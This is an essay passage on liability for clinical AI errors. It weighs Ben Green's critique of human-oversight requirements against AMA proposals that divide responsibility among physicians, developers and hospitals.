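The case for a duty on clinicians is that they are the last people who can stop a bad decision before it reaches the patient. A doctor who may have to answer for an error has a reason to read the scan again or ask another question. If nobody is responsible, everyone may assume that somebody else has checked. A speaker on an AMA panel said that physicians who use AI should understand they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics. The speaker also wanted developers to disclose what their tools can and cannot do.

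Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, made the opposing case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to overrule the software, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these requirements with experiments on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require.

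Green argues that such policies can do harm as well as fail. Because a person has the final say, an agency can justify using an algorithm that it would otherwise have to fix or abandon. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the blame falls on the front-line worker who accepted its output, not on the managers who bought the algorithm or the company that built it.

In an Alabama court case over a death and a tool that screened for heart abnormalities, the requirement for a human decision, which should protect patients, protected the software developer. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer was not held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

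Green's argument does not transfer completely to medicine. The policies concerned governments, where an official may know little about a person beyond the file. A doctor can examine the patient, and some of the evidence on clinicians is more encouraging than Green's conclusion. For example, incorrect AI assistance did not mislead the primary care physicians who assessed photographs of rashes. A duty to check could plausibly make doctors more careful about errors that are visible in a single case. It is unclear how much more careful, because no trial described so far compared clinicians who faced legal consequences with clinicians who didn't.

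Green's argument is much stronger for a group-level disparity. The threat of legal action does not let a doctor see how the software treated patients at other clinics. It might even make the disparity harder to find, if doctors who fear a lawsuit avoid keeping written records of the times they followed a bad recommendation.

The AMA set out its own framework for dividing responsibility in October 2026. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties, on the grounds that much of how AI is built and installed is beyond physicians' control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that it also criticises indemnification clauses, in which one party agrees to cover another's legal costs. Such a clause could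 leave a hospital paying for a developer's mistake.

In November the AMA went further and asked for laws to shield physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and publish their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for harmful errors. One of its examples is a plausible recommendation based on an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may have no way to check the inputs.

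The AMA represents the doctors it wants to protect, and shielding them completely would give them less reason to question an output that contradicts what they see in the patient. The argument about inputs is still sound. It would be fairer to hold doctors responsible for errors they could have recognised, and developers and hospitals responsible for those detectable only in pooled data.

The other parties also want somebody else to do the monitoring. Hospitals generally say that developers should do it, because many systems are too opaque for users to find flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has urged the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. If patients sue, these organisations may blame one another. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, expects patients to have trouble getting information about how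 a product works and proving that it caused their injury.

Green would instead put the burden of proof on the institution before it adopts an algorithm. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the task and provide evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A hospital considering the care-management score could have met the second requirement with a trial run. It already had the records to compare the patients doctors chose with the sickest patients, as Obermeyer and colleagues later did.
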